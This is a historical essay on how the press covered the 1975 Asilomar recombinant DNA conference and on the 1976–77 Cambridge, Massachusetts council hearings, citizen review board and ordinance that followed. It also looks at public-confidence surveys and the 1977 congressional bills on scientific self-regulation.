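| July 1975 | *Saturday Review* | "Should we tamper with heredity?" |
| September 1975 | *Chicago Tribune* magazine | "The great promise and grave peril of genetic manipulation" |
| October 1975 | Baltimore *Sunday Sun* | "Bacterial experiments offer promise—and danger" |
| December 1975 | *Reader's Digest* | "Is science creating dangerous new bacteria?" |
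| June 1976 | *Ms.* | "Genetic engineers: now that they've gone too far, can they stop?" |
| July 1976 | *U.S. News & World Report* | "Science's newest magic, a blessing or a curse" |

John Fried wrote both the *Sunday Sun* and *Reader's Digest* articles. His October headline in the *Sunday Sun* mentioned both promise and danger. Two months later, his headline in *Reader's Digest*, which had a huge general readership, mentioned only the danger. He may have changed his mind, but a different editor is the more likely explanation.

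Besides Rogers, at least seven of the sixteen reporters from Asilomar wrote about genetic engineering again before the end of 1976, some of them for several publications. Nicholas Wade, who worked for *Science*, also wrote for *New Scientist* and the *Washington Post*. Norman wrote for *Technology Review* as well as *Nature*, and Cristine Russell covered the subject for *BioScience* and then for the popular magazine *Science Digest*. Someone who read two or three publications might therefore get the same person's view in each, which helps explain why so much of the coverage framed the subject in the same way. Staying on the story also meant that the writers understood the rules well enough to notice changes. In November 1975, Wade wrote in *Science* that an NIH group had stirred up a storm "by drafting laxer rules," and by December his headline was about strict rules.

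Even well-informed reporters could disagree about what the news was. On February 10, 1976, while the NIH was still working on permanent guidelines, the *Washington Post* ran a story by Stuart Auerbach, another of the sixteen, under the headline "Scientists split on rules for genetic experiments." The same day, the *New York Times* ran a story by Harold Schmeck under the headline "Progress reported in developing bacteria safe for gene tests." Five days later, nearly a year after the conference, the *Times* published Powledge (1976), *The Genetic Engineers Still Await Guidelines*.

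Scientists themselves wrote some of the most worrying articles. Robert Sinsheimer, who had favored caution at Asilomar, published "Troubled dawn for genetic engineering" in *New Scientist* in October 1975. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote to *Science* the next June "on the dangers of genetic meddling." In August 1976, the *New York Times Magazine* ran a several-page article by another biochemist, Liebe Cavalieri, headlined "New strains of life—or death." Lederberg, by contrast, had asked in the magazine *Prism* whether fear would "rob us" of the benefits of DNA splicing.

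Reporters followed their sources, so it is too simple to say that they took a responsible scientific agreement and frightened people with it. In February 1975, most of the leading researchers were in one room and supported one document, and the headlines were about their agreement. The headlines turned to dispute a year later, when the researchers were attacking one another's judgment in print. The weakness of this method was that it made the coverage look calmest when the scientists were most united, which was not necessarily when they were most likely to be right.

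Not every newspaper was alarmed. One week after Cavalieri's article, the Los Angeles Times published *A New Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (1976), with the subtitle "Biologists Have Taken Extraordinary Steps to Minimize Risk." The article raised the prospect of "rather spectacular" practical benefits, including a possible way to learn more about cancer. Berg was more modest on the *MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, a television news program, where he said that the most practical benefit would be knowledge of how human chromosomes are built and how they work.

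In 1977, Time's "Doomsday" covered both the fear and the safeguards. It quoted a critic's joke that this was probably the first time in history that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade." It also explained the NIH guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory security and continued to ban the most dangerous experiments. As an example of the highest level, it described a gleaming white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence at the NIH. The description probably made readers feel less safe, although the trailer was there to protect them.

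Unfortunately for the scientists, Time put "Doomsday" in a headline in 1977 just as experts were becoming less afraid that the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* might turn into a dangerous gut microbe. According to Fredrickson, a conference at Falmouth that same year concluded that this was not a serious hazard. The plasmid group had already included similar calculations in its report at Asilomar, but the debate there had moved too fast for anyone to think them through.

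The newspaper writer Walter Sullivan also blurred some of the history in an article catalogued as *Legislative the Laboratories*. He explained the fear that bacteria with an "unnatural" load of genes might escape and cause an epidemic that few people could resist, then said that biologists had met at Asilomar "to consider a voluntary moratorium." They had already been observing one for seven months and had met to decide how to end it. Most of them hoped to resume the work, but a reader of Sullivan's article could easily have thought they were still deciding whether to stop.

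### Money and the missing public

In October 1974, four months before the conference, Miranda Robertson reported in *Nature* that the British chemical company ICI was investing in genetic engineering. Company representatives also attended Asilomar, as Cobb notes, and scientists there already hoped that engineered bacteria might make drugs such as insulin. Yet the headlines in *Nature* and *Science News* in March 1975 were about strains and guidelines and didn't mention who might profit from the research.

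The NIH enforced its rules mainly by withholding grants, a penalty that didn't affect companies spending their own money. By September 1976, this gap was clear enough that the *Washington Post* ran a story by Morton Mintz headlined "U.S. in dark on industry DNA efforts." Reporters could have asked about company research nineteen months earlier at Asilomar, where the people who could have answered were present. A story that opened with company research would also have given readers a reason to doubt that the scientists had the whole problem under control.

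The absence of public members reached the headlines in a similar way. Norman, whose first report had been about weak strains, wrote "The public's case is put" for *Nature* in February 1976. That month *Technology Review* published his "Genetics and the common man." The lawyers and the open letter had both raised the point at Asilomar, so it was hardly new to him. It probably became easier to write about once there were hearings to attend and officials to quote. In February 1975 the public had no spokesman on the program, so reporters who built their stories from what speakers said would have had less to write about the issue.

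Berg raised the point himself on television in *The Gene Engineers*, a *Nova* documentary that introduced recombinant DNA as a technique giving scientists "unprecedented power to manipulate nature." He said he had dropped his tumor virus experiment in 1971 because he had begun to wonder "whether it was my prerogative" to decide for the people who worked with him and around him. He would have taken the risk if he alone had been exposed to it. Berg was talking about a single laboratory, but viewers who lived near one could also ask whether the scientists at Asilomar had the right to decide for them.

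McElheny thought that the scientists had conducted their experiment in self-regulation "very publicly" and that it had failed to protect them from outside control. In another interview, *Asilomar as a poor model for the interaction of science and society*, he said self-regulation "wasn't keeping the wolf from the door" and pointed to the hearings that followed in city councils, the California and New York legislatures, and Congress.

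## How did recombinant DNA become a public fight in Cambridge, Massachusetts?

The most famous of the city council hearings that followed Asilomar took place in Cambridge, the home of Harvard and MIT, on June 23 and July 7, 1976. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA experiments, and several of its biologists objected. A local weekly put the dispute on its cover, and the mayor, a longtime opponent of the university, brought it before the council. The council paused the riskier research while a board of residents studied it. In February 1977, the council let the work go ahead under the first local law on recombinant DNA in the United States.

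### Two rooms in the Biological Laboratories

In the spring of 1976, when the NIH guidelines were nearly finished, Harvard's molecular biologists were planning to convert two rooms into a P3 laboratory. P3 was the second strictest of the guidelines' four levels and called for restricted entry and filters on outgoing air. According to Leber, the plan came from Mark Ptashne, and the NIH was to provide $500,000. The rooms were in the university's Biological Laboratories, which *Send In The Clones* (Chira, 1978) described as rundown and infested with insects.

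In April, Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard professor of biology, wrote to a university committee that she was "frankly terrified at the idea of playing evolution." Her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, also opposed the plan. In late May, the faculty's Committee on Research Policy held a forum in the Science Center, and The Harvard Crimson listed the biologists Hubbard, Ptashne, Richard Lewontin and Matthew Meselson as speakers. Lewontin wanted to know whether the research would create "potentially very infectious and dangerous organisms." Meselson, whom Cobb thought the Asilomar organizers should have invited, became one of the research's leading defenders in Cambridge.

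The Branton Committee, a group of Harvard scientists, studied the plans and agreed that the building could safely house the laboratory. The Committee on Research Policy approved the experiments on June 4, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*. Up to this point, the university had handled the matter much as the biologists had at Asilomar. Scientists had disagreed openly in front of other scientists, and then an internal body had decided.

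But at least one outsider, the city councilor Barbara Ackerman, had gone to the committee's meeting to hear about the laboratory. According to *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), an episode of the Science History Institute's podcast *Distillations*, she had watched *The Andromeda Strain* the night before. In that film, a deadly organism from space eats through the seals of a supposedly secure government laboratory.

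### "Biohazards at Harvard"

The *Boston Phoenix*, an alternative weekly, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on the cover of its June 8, 1976, issue. Leber credits the article to Gottlieb and a co-author. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* quotes the article's subtitle, which warned of new life forms and of "dangers which the public knows little about." The writers said that no Harvard official could guarantee the safety of the laboratory or the experiments, and that several officials were convinced some microorganisms would escape. This was less damning than it sounds, because the NIH guidelines also relied on weakened bacteria, but few *Phoenix* readers would have known that.

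Accounts differ on how Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan. In Leber's version, he read about it in the *Phoenix*, spoke to Hubbard and Wald, and then proposed a hearing. Eisendrath (1977), writing for the Associated Press, also places the headline before anyone had told the mayor of a danger. In the podcast, Ackerman brings him the news. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher 1977), published in *Science for the People*, describes her attending Harvard's meeting just as the *Phoenix* broke the story. Both versions are plausible, and he may well have heard the news twice within a few days.

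Vellucci was in his early sixties, came from a working-class family and had lived in Cambridge all his life. He had built a career on provoking Harvard, and once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot. But he also had closer ties to laboratories than most politicians. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who opposed the research, recalled that many of Vellucci's relatives washed and sterilized glassware in the biology buildings. In the press release announcing the hearings, the mayor imagined a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator."

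### Two nights at City Hall

The first hearing began with high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land" and lasted until about two in the morning. A banner read "No recombination without representation." The NIH released its guidelines the same day, and Maxine Singer, who had helped organize Asilomar, brought a copy to Cambridge. The debate was less spontaneous than it looked on television. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides at both meetings.

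MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the hearings, begins with Vellucci asking whether the people at the table are the delegation from Harvard. He tells them to give their names, addresses and titles, and to "refrain from using the alphabet," meaning abbreviations such as P3, NIH and DNA. "Most of us in this room, including myself, are laypeople," he explains. The scientists had to make themselves understood by people who could stop their work. At Asilomar, it was the reporters who had struggled with the technical language, and they had needed tape recorders to get the sentences right.

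Ptashne spoke next, in plain language, and said that no known dangerous organism had ever come out of a recombinant DNA experiment. David Clem, a councilor, repeated the statement and asked "just what the hell" he would do if he did produce one. As Ptashne began to answer, Vellucci called out, "Don't put it in the sewer." Even Ptashne laughed. He then said that the chance was extremely low, lower than the risk of crossing a street, and Clem told him he had not answered the question.

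Clem was right about that. He had asked what the laboratory would do after an accident, and Ptashne had told him how unlikely an accident was. Neither of them used technical terms, though scientists often blame such exchanges on the public's ignorance of them. Vellucci's question was much less reasonable. He demanded "an absolute 100% certain guarantee" of no possible risk, which nobody could honestly give for any laboratory. Sydney Brenner had used nearly the same demand at Asilomar to make his colleagues accept precautions, but in Cambridge it became an argument for a ban.

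Clem later said he soon found he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how the scientists had written the rules. He asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military. She said the question was unexpected and off topic. Clem thought it was the fundamental issue, because people with a vested interest in an activity should not both promote and regulate it. King compared the guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry.

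Singer, who had been one of the more cautious biologists, was in an awkward position. She told the council she was surprised to find herself "among those who are not concerned." Her caution was a good reason to trust her judgment, but Clem's objection would have applied to any scientist, however careful.

Saundra Graham, another councilor, asked why the question had "been dropped in our laps." King answered that choosing between pipettes was a scientific issue, but whether to do the research at all was social policy. He said the people of Cambridge should decide because they paid the taxes and bore the risk. Vellucci asked whether any of the scientists had ever bothered to write to the mayor and council about what they intended to do in the city.

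### How long did the pause last?

By Eisendrath's account, the first hearing ended with the biologists close to panic over Mayor Vellucci's resolution to ban the work for two years. Ptashne told him that the ban would stop virtually every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department. Tempers cooled over the next two weeks. On July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause and decided to set up a review board.

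Histories of the dispute give the length of the pause as three, six or seven months. The council voted for three months in July. The *Crimson*'s recent history says the council then added another three, for a total of six. Harvard Magazine's *Cambridge Once Fought Harvard's DNA Research. Now There's a Play About It* also gives six, but misdates the first vote to July 1977. An older Harvard Crimson article, *Red Tape and DNA*, says the extension was four months, for a total of seven, which matches the "seven months of delays" reported in The Economist's *One city's concern* in February 1977.

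The pause in recombinant DNA research probably lasted seven months, from July 7, 1976, to February 7, 1977, when the council passed its ordinance. A three-month extension would have run out in early January, just as the council received the review board's report, and the councilors probably wouldn't have let the research restart while they were considering it. They probably either extended the pause twice or treated the second period as lasting until they voted, and only the council's minutes could show which.

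*Science for the People*, writing within weeks, described the pause as a "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only, though some accounts say that the city stopped all recombinant DNA research. Less tightly contained work continued at both universities. The magazine had no reason to understate the council's action, and it complained that the permitted experiments might be just as dangerous and had fewer barriers around them.

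The moratorium therefore delayed less laboratory work than its length suggests. The Harvard Crimson reported that MIT's P3 laboratories had been ready since late December, while Harvard's would not be finished until June. Given those dates, the moratorium held up finished P3 laboratories for about six weeks at MIT and not at all at Harvard. According to Gizmodo, Tom Maniatis, a young assistant professor who later developed important methods for isolating genes, also took his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor because of the controversy.

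### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The council left the choice of board members to the city manager, James L. Sullivan, who explained himself in a letter of August 6. Sullivan (1976) had considered putting supporters and opponents on the board together with some neutral citizens. He rejected this because the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists. The council had the problem in the first place because scientists disagreed, he wrote, and it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. Instead he appointed nine residents:

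| Member | Occupation or position |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale | Physician, city commissioner of health and hospitals, first chair |
| Daniel Hayes | Businessman, former mayor and councilor |
| Mary Lucille Banach | Nun, secretary to a hospital's board of directors |
| John Brusch | Physician certified in infectious diseases |
| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |
| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of a policy program at Tufts University |
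| William LeMessurier | Structural engineer |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighborhood committee, director of a family services agency |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former councilor and former chair of a health and hospitals committee |

Comunale gave up his vote on the board because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members, four men and four women. Hayes became chairman. The conflict was real, since Comunale was the commissioner of health and hospitals, whom the board was supposed to advise. Later accounts often say the board had seven members.

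The board included a former mayor, another former councilor and several people with hospital experience, though popular retellings make it sound like a random group of passersby. None of the members did biological research, but they included a specialist in infectious disease and a public health nurse, who had the kind of experience that the plasmid group at Asilomar had lacked. For the question the board had to answer, its expertise was not obviously worse than that of a group of molecular biologists.

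Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The board was to review the NIH guidelines, containment methods, arrangements for checking that laboratories complied, and procedures for accidents such as fires. It could not make law, but it could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory designs and safety committee reports, and take questions from residents.

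The members met for more than four months, in both open and closed sessions. They heard roughly 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Park and Thacher list NIH officials, famous scientists, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People among the witnesses. The technicians were an important addition because scientists at Asilomar had discussed the risks to laboratory workers without any of those workers on the program. The board worked somewhat like a jury, listening to each side in turn, and one member compared its final agreement to jurors wearing each other out.

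In the meantime, researchers campaigned. They had answered hostile questions at a microphone in July, and by the autumn they were explaining their work to passersby. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who later won a Nobel Prize, recalled setting up counters on the street and bringing council representatives into the laboratories. Supporters and opponents ran rival booths at an outdoor market in Kendall Square. About 200 people visited the supporters' booth, where ten professors and graduate students were on hand, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Curious, Idle Cluster by Booths*.

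### What the board recommended and the council adopted

The board agreed in December that the research could go ahead, and in January it sent the council a report that all its members supported. They wanted laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines and also to monitor workers' health and check whether engineered organisms survived or escaped, among other measures. They also called for stronger safety committees in the universities and a new one for the city. They asked the federal government for a registry of people working with recombinant DNA and for guidelines that covered industry. Krimsky explained that the registry would help researchers find illnesses that took years to appear, a danger the NIH had paid less attention to.

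Accounts differ on how much stricter the board's rules were than the NIH's. The *Crimson*'s history calls them "only slightly more stringent," while Park and Thacher thought them significantly stricter. *The Economist* noted that the board believed neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known. The technical additions do look modest, given that the board could have recommended a ban. Its report was much bolder about who should make such decisions. The board wrote that knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks," and that such choices "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment."

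The board thus accepted most of the rules that had grown out of Asilomar but rejected the authority on which scientists had begun writing them. This is the strongest evidence from Cambridge that people can trust scientists' work without seeing scientific self-rule as legitimate. After spending 100 hours on that work, a group of residents found it mostly sound but still did not think the scientists should have the final say.

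The council voted on February 7, 1977. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported that all eight of the board's proposals passed easily, while Vellucci's amendment to ban the research failed. Park and Thacher say that an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 work lost by six votes to five, but the council had only nine members, so that count must be wrong. Vellucci then joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance and produced an affidavit recording that he had done so only after losing.

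The ordinance barred any experiment that needed more protection than a P3 laboratory and an "EK-2" host, a grade of weakened *E. coli*. It created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee recombinant DNA research. It also held privately funded research to the same rules as NIH-funded research, so companies in Cambridge were no longer free to ignore the NIH guidelines.

The fiercest argument that evening was about the committee's expenses, which Vellucci put at $11,000 to $24,000 a year. He wanted Harvard and MIT to pay. Francis Duehay, another councilor, suggested that having institutions pay for their own regulation would create a conflict of interest. Clem had raised the same principle with Singer in the summer.

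Ackerman had by now changed sides, though she may never have firmly opposed the research. She got the board's proposals past Vellucci and told the *Crimson* that the research was worthwhile. If scientists could not do it in their laboratories, she said, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont," a neighboring suburb.

Cobb says the Harvard laboratory at the center of the dispute was never commissioned and became offices, while the podcast's presenter says it was never built. Cobb's version better fits the reports in The Harvard Crimson (1978). In October 1978, the newspaper reported that the city's committee had inspected the laboratory, questioned staff about accidents and waste, and planned to rule within days. Donald Dressler, the committee's chairman, wanted to take even "senseless acts of vandalism" into account. The newspaper also warned that Harvard's time and money might have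 been wasted, because the NIH was loosening its rules.

### Did reporting on Asilomar lead to Cambridge?

The *Boston Globe* had a reporter at Asilomar, so Cambridge was better placed than most cities to learn about recombinant DNA early, but the hearings suggest that it had learned little. Vellucci asked whether everyone in the room had *E. coli* inside them, which was what had first alarmed biologists. Graham asked what benefits to expect from "DNA." More than fifteen months after the conference, the *Phoenix* could still tell its readers that the public knew little of the dangers.

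People in Cambridge at the time also dated the dispute to the summer of 1976. The Harvard Crimson's *The Inevitability of Discovery*, written the week after the council's vote, said that only the university's scientists and administrators had been involved until a few weeks earlier. The Crimson's *Town Gown Relations* said that most people had expected Harvard's approval to end the matter, but then the mayor got involved. King does not remember a journalist interviewing him until after the hearings. Before that, he says, it was "kind of an abstract issue."

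There is some evidence on the other side. When the *Crimson* announced Harvard's forum in May 1976, before the *Phoenix* had published anything, it told readers that the research had first received "wide public attention" through Asilomar. Its writers expected students and professors to recognize the name. But they also said that the scientists at Asilomar had recommended a temporary ban, when the scientists had voted to end one. If that was what writers at a university newspaper remembered, the coverage had left them with a vague sense of danger but no knowledge of the conference's main result.

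A vague sense of danger could still have made the *Phoenix*'s audience more receptive. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day in 2026 that people saw the scientists' willingness to pause during the city's review as an admission of guilt: "Where there's smoke, there's fire." Someone who had read about the earlier moratorium, in 1974, could have drawn the same conclusion.

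Ann Arbor, home of the University of Michigan, had its own dispute over a recombinant DNA laboratory in early 1976, before Cambridge did, even though no newspaper there had sent a reporter to Asilomar. Susan Wright, a faculty member, raised the alarm, and a two-day forum drew more than 600 people. The two faculty committees responsible then gave nearly unanimous approval. Eisendrath called the Michigan debate "polite sparring" and the one in Cambridge a brawl, and he attributed the difference largely to the people involved. Ann Arbor's mayor was a soft-spoken biology professor who quietly tabled a motion when he learned it would lose. Cambridge had Vellucci, and the critics there included a Nobel laureate who went on national television.

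Two cities are limited evidence, but they show that a serious local dispute could start without a local reporter at Asilomar. In both, a university proposed a laboratory and some of its own faculty objected. Cambridge also had an exposé and a mayor who welcomed the fight. Those conditions seem enough to explain why the dispute became a public fight there in June 1976, and coverage of Asilomar the year before adds little to the explanation.

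The conference itself influenced the Cambridge fight more than the news stories about it did. The containment levels grew out of Asilomar, and without them Harvard would not have been proposing a "P3" laboratory. The objections to scientific self-rule also carried over from Asilomar to Cambridge, through people who did not depend on newspapers to learn about the conference. The Harvard Crimson's *Keeping Science Accountable* names four members of Science for the People's Boston chapter who joined Wald in opposing the laboratory: King, Lewontin, Steven Chorover of MIT and Jonathan Beckwith. Beckwith had signed the open letter to Asilomar, and in Cambridge he and his allies could make the same argument to elected officials.

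### Panic or good judgment?

The argument that Cambridge panicked rests mainly on events in the summer of 1976. Mayor Vellucci warned on television that anything might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein." One councilor's mail ran about thirty to one against the research. A group called the Safety for Cambridge Residents Committee wrote to the *Cambridge Chronicle* that a nuclear accident would at least kill people quickly, whereas with DNA testing the end might be "lingering and painful." The following year, Vellucci wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about two reports in the *Boston Herald American* that concerned him greatly. He treated newspaper stories as grounds for action, and he nearly obtained a two-year ban.

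Krimsky thought the board had disproved the skeptics who believed citizens could not grasp a complex technical debate. As a member, he was hardly impartial, but the board's recommendations support him and suggest good judgment. The board asked for extra monitoring and insisted that private research follow the rules, which it would not have done if it had simply deferred to Harvard. It also declined to recommend the ban that most of the mail demanded, as it would have done if the public mood had ruled it.

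*Cambridge Day* says that the existing data was on the supporters' side, but that they also had "the more polished argument," so a skeptic could say that the scientists won by better salesmanship. Park and Thacher admired the board for showing that people without expertise could judge experts, but thought it had been too moderate because the world was watching. They complained that it had not asked who would profit from the research or what the technology was for. This is mostly a criticism of Sullivan's instructions, which limited the board to public health, much as the Asilomar organizers had limited their agenda to safety. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, thinks that fear of the research was both "overblown and under blown," because almost everyone worried about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

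Leber argues that historians, the press, Science for the People and Vellucci himself all helped turn Cambridge into a founding myth of public participation, though the events were less revolutionary. He says MIT's own collection of interviews and recordings on the controversy, which became a source for many later studies, also contributed to the myth. This is a good reason to be cautious about the famous exchanges at the hearings, which people have replayed because they were much more dramatic than the board's 100 hours of work.

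Headlines forced the Cambridge council to act, and the delay that followed gave the board time to think carefully. Unlike at Asilomar, the publicity came before anything was final, so residents could demand a say. It also led to two very heated hearings and badly frightened the biochemistry department.

Clem made a similar point when the city marked the fiftieth anniversary in June 2026. He told GBH News (*Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026) that sending the issue to a committee took it away from grandstanding politicians and "neutralized it by slowing things down." The MIT Museum and Central Square Theater staged the hearing as a play in the original council chamber, and audience members then talked with the cast about present-day technology and risk. Michael John Gorman, the museum's director, told *Harvard Magazine* that with AI and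 synthetic biology, too, "we cannot afford to leave the citizens behind."

Many of the anniversary tributes were about money. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist and Nobel laureate who had sat in the audience in 1976, said that the settled rules made Cambridge the perfect place for Biogen, the drug company he co-founded. Clem, who had become one of the main developers of laboratory buildings in Kendall Square, credited the rules with making the city the "go-to place" for biotechnology. Both men prospered as the industry grew there. Hadley (2026) acknowledged in the invitation, *MIT STS Symposium for the 50th Anniversary*, that Sharp and his wife had also helped pay for the play and for a symposium at the museum.

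King never founded a company, so he has less reason to praise the result. He would have liked stronger rules, but he called the ones Cambridge adopted a step forward for public and occupational health. He also agrees that they helped the industry, because companies minded rules less when they knew what the rules were. Even Vellucci came around, cutting the ribbon at Biogen's first Cambridge laboratory and saying that he liked recombinant DNA experiments, "particularly when they pay taxes." About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city, and a successor to the committee created in 1977 still oversees them.

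## Did admitting the press win public trust?

The surveys and politics of the 1970s offer little evidence that admitting reporters to Asilomar won public trust. Americans had about as much confidence in the leaders of science in 1975 as in 1973, according to a survey that did not cover recombinant DNA. In 1977, members of Congress introduced bills to take control of the rules away from scientists. The bills failed, but by then biologists had campaigned against them and had new evidence that the research was safer than they had feared.

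### Three accounts of the publicity

In a 2004 essay, Paul Berg counted public trust as the conference's first achievement. He gave most of the credit to the scientists for raising the alarm against their own interests, but he thought the reporters had "undeniably" added to that trust. He believed the public could tell that scientists had acted promptly, through "transparent deliberations" and with some sacrifice, and that they had settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He conceded that many colleagues had lost patience with the arguments that followed, but he believed that informing the public had built support for a cautious approach. He also noted that Congress never passed a restrictive law.

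Berg was far less satisfied in 1977. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine profile in Distillations, quotes a letter he wrote to a senator that year, which said the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues. In March, the television journalist Jim Lehrer asked him whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been the right thing to do at the time, but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again. He was traveling to city councils, universities and public forums to head off local restrictions and hardly had time for research.

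Berg may well have seen the dispute differently in 1977, while it was still going on, than he did in 2004, after he had won. He warned in 2004 that "faulty memory" had obscured some of the history. Still, he spent 1977 asking for the public's trust, which he should not have had to do if the conference had gained it in February 1975.

James Watson suggested the 1975 meeting and signed the call for a moratorium that proposed it, but by the time the meeting took place, he thought he had been a "jackass" to sign. In 1977, he called the affair "hopelessly overblown" and a "tactical mistake" by scientists frightened by dangers they had imagined. It reminded him of the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s for a war that never came. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, had also worried that the debate would "disturb the public unnecessarily" and lead to harmful restrictions on all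 research.

Watson objected more to the moratorium than to the reporters. If he was right, the damage began with the moratorium in July 1974, and excluding the press from the conference seven months later would have done little to limit it.

In *Taking responsibility*, the historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) says Asilomar is popularly seen as a model of how scientists can secure public trust by governing themselves. He thinks this approach may win "public acquiescence" and protect scientists' autonomy for a time, but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust." Brandt says the scientists met "largely behind closed doors," although she knows that reporters were present. Sheldon Krimsky similarly objected to the narrow guest list. If these critics of scientific self-rule are right, the press could spread a flattering picture of responsible scientists while outsiders had no more say than before.

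Acquiescence covers people who stop objecting for any reason. They may trust the scientists, or they may have lost the argument or grown bored with it. Berg treats the absence of lasting opposition as a sign of trust, so his claim needs evidence of why people stopped objecting.

### What the surveys measured

The best yearly figures come from the General Social Survey, which NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, has run since the early 1970s. Interviewers asked about "the people running these institutions" and offered three answers: a great deal of confidence, only some, or hardly any. The percentages below are for people who answered "a great deal," as given in the National Science Board's *Public confidence in institutional leaders, by type of institution* (2020):

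| Year | People interviewed | Scientific community | Medicine | Press | Average of twelve institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1,504 | 37 | 54 | 23 | 30.1 |
| 1974 | 1,484 | 45 | 61 | 25 | 33.4 |
| 1975 | 1,490 | 37 | 51 | 24 | 25.4 |
| 1976 | 1,499 | 42 | 54 | 28 | 28.6 |
| 1977 | 1,530 | 41 | 53 | 25 | 31.4 |
| 1978 | 1,532 | 36 | 46 | 20 | 24.1 |
| 1980 | 1,468 | 41 | 53 | 22 | 26.0 |

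Americans' confidence in the leaders of science fell by eight points between 1974 and 1975, the year of the conference, but so did the average for all twelve institutions. Confidence fell in every one, including organized religion, education and major companies. Molecular biologists are very unlikely to have caused such a general decline, so the drop for science is weak evidence against Berg's view.

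The recovery in 1976 is equally poor evidence for Berg, because the average rose too. With about 1,500 people in each survey, sampling error alone could move a figure by about two and a half points either way, so the difference between 1976 and 1977 means nothing. There is a further reason for caution. The polling firm Louis Harris and Associates asked similar questions in the same period, and its results frequently disagreed with NORC's, according to Tom W. Smith, in *Can We Have Confidence in Confidence?*

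NORC's question also measured trust in a very general sense and had no bearing on legitimacy, which was at issue in the dispute over Asilomar. Someone could have great confidence in the leaders of science without ever having heard of a plasmid, and could still believe that a city council should decide whether a university may build a laboratory for risky experiments.

A slightly more relevant Harris survey in 1980 found that 58 percent of Americans thought the benefits of science would outweigh the risks, according to *Mixed views of biotech*, an article in *Science*. A 1987 report on public perceptions of biotechnology, based on interviews with 1,273 adults, put the figure at 62 percent. The rise is small given the later survey's margin of error of 2 to 3 percent, and both figures are for science as a whole.

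None of these surveys measures the effect of Asilomar, but they make the most dramatic claims on each side harder to believe. The University of Wisconsin–Madison has pointed out that the share of people with great confidence in scientific leaders has changed little since 1973. It stayed between 35 and 45 percent in the surveys up to 2018 and was highest in 1974, the year before the reporters went to Asilomar. Scientists' general standing does not seem to have risen because of the conference or collapsed because of the scare that followed.

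This stability also counts against Hurlbut's argument if by distrust he means a low opinion of scientific leaders. Between 1973 and 2018, the share of people with great confidence in the press fell from 23 to 13 percent, and in Congress from 23 to 6 percent, while confidence in science held steady. But a person can think well of scientists and become suspicious only when they claim the right to settle a particular question by themselves. Hurlbut is writing about this kind of claim, and a general survey would miss the distrust of it.

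### The bills in Congress

The bills of 1977 are better evidence of legitimacy because they dealt with who should make and enforce the rules. Early that year, Representative Richard Ottinger of New York introduced a resolution calling recombinant DNA research "potentially devastating" to Americans' health and safety. He wanted strict compliance with the NIH guidelines, enforced by fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an eleven-member national commission, made up mostly of nonscientists, to license and regulate laboratories. By 1978, according to Distillations, members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills.

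Congress had been interested in the technology since at least 1976, when thirty representatives requested a study of it (Office of Technology Assessment, *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, 1981). A House subcommittee then held twelve days of hearings between March 29 and September 8, 1977 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977, title page).

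Ottinger and Kennedy objected to different parts of scientific self-rule. Ottinger was willing to use rules that scientists had largely written, but he wanted them to have the force of law. Kennedy wanted to change who wrote and applied the rules. His plan challenged Asilomar more directly because it would have given a majority to the kind of people the organizers had not invited. After two years of coverage, much of it respectful at first, he still did not think scientists should keep control.

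Berg fought the bills. He told Congress that trying to "govern the content and methods of scientific enquiry" would stifle creativity and discourage young scientists from entering the field. When a California legislator implied that Berg supported a state bill that would permanently require standards at least as strict as the NIH's, he replied in a letter that he was "unalterably opposed" to it. He also complained that the subject had become "charged with hysteria" and full of "intrigue, distrust, and cynicism," which is hard to reconcile with his later claim about trust.

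By early 1978, the pressure was easing. In February, Berg drafted a revision of the 1974 call for a moratorium. He wrote that more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment," and that the past four years had "strikingly altered our assessment." He never published it, because he no longer needed to. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in the face of opposition from scientists, and the other legislators lost interest as the predicted disasters did not happen.

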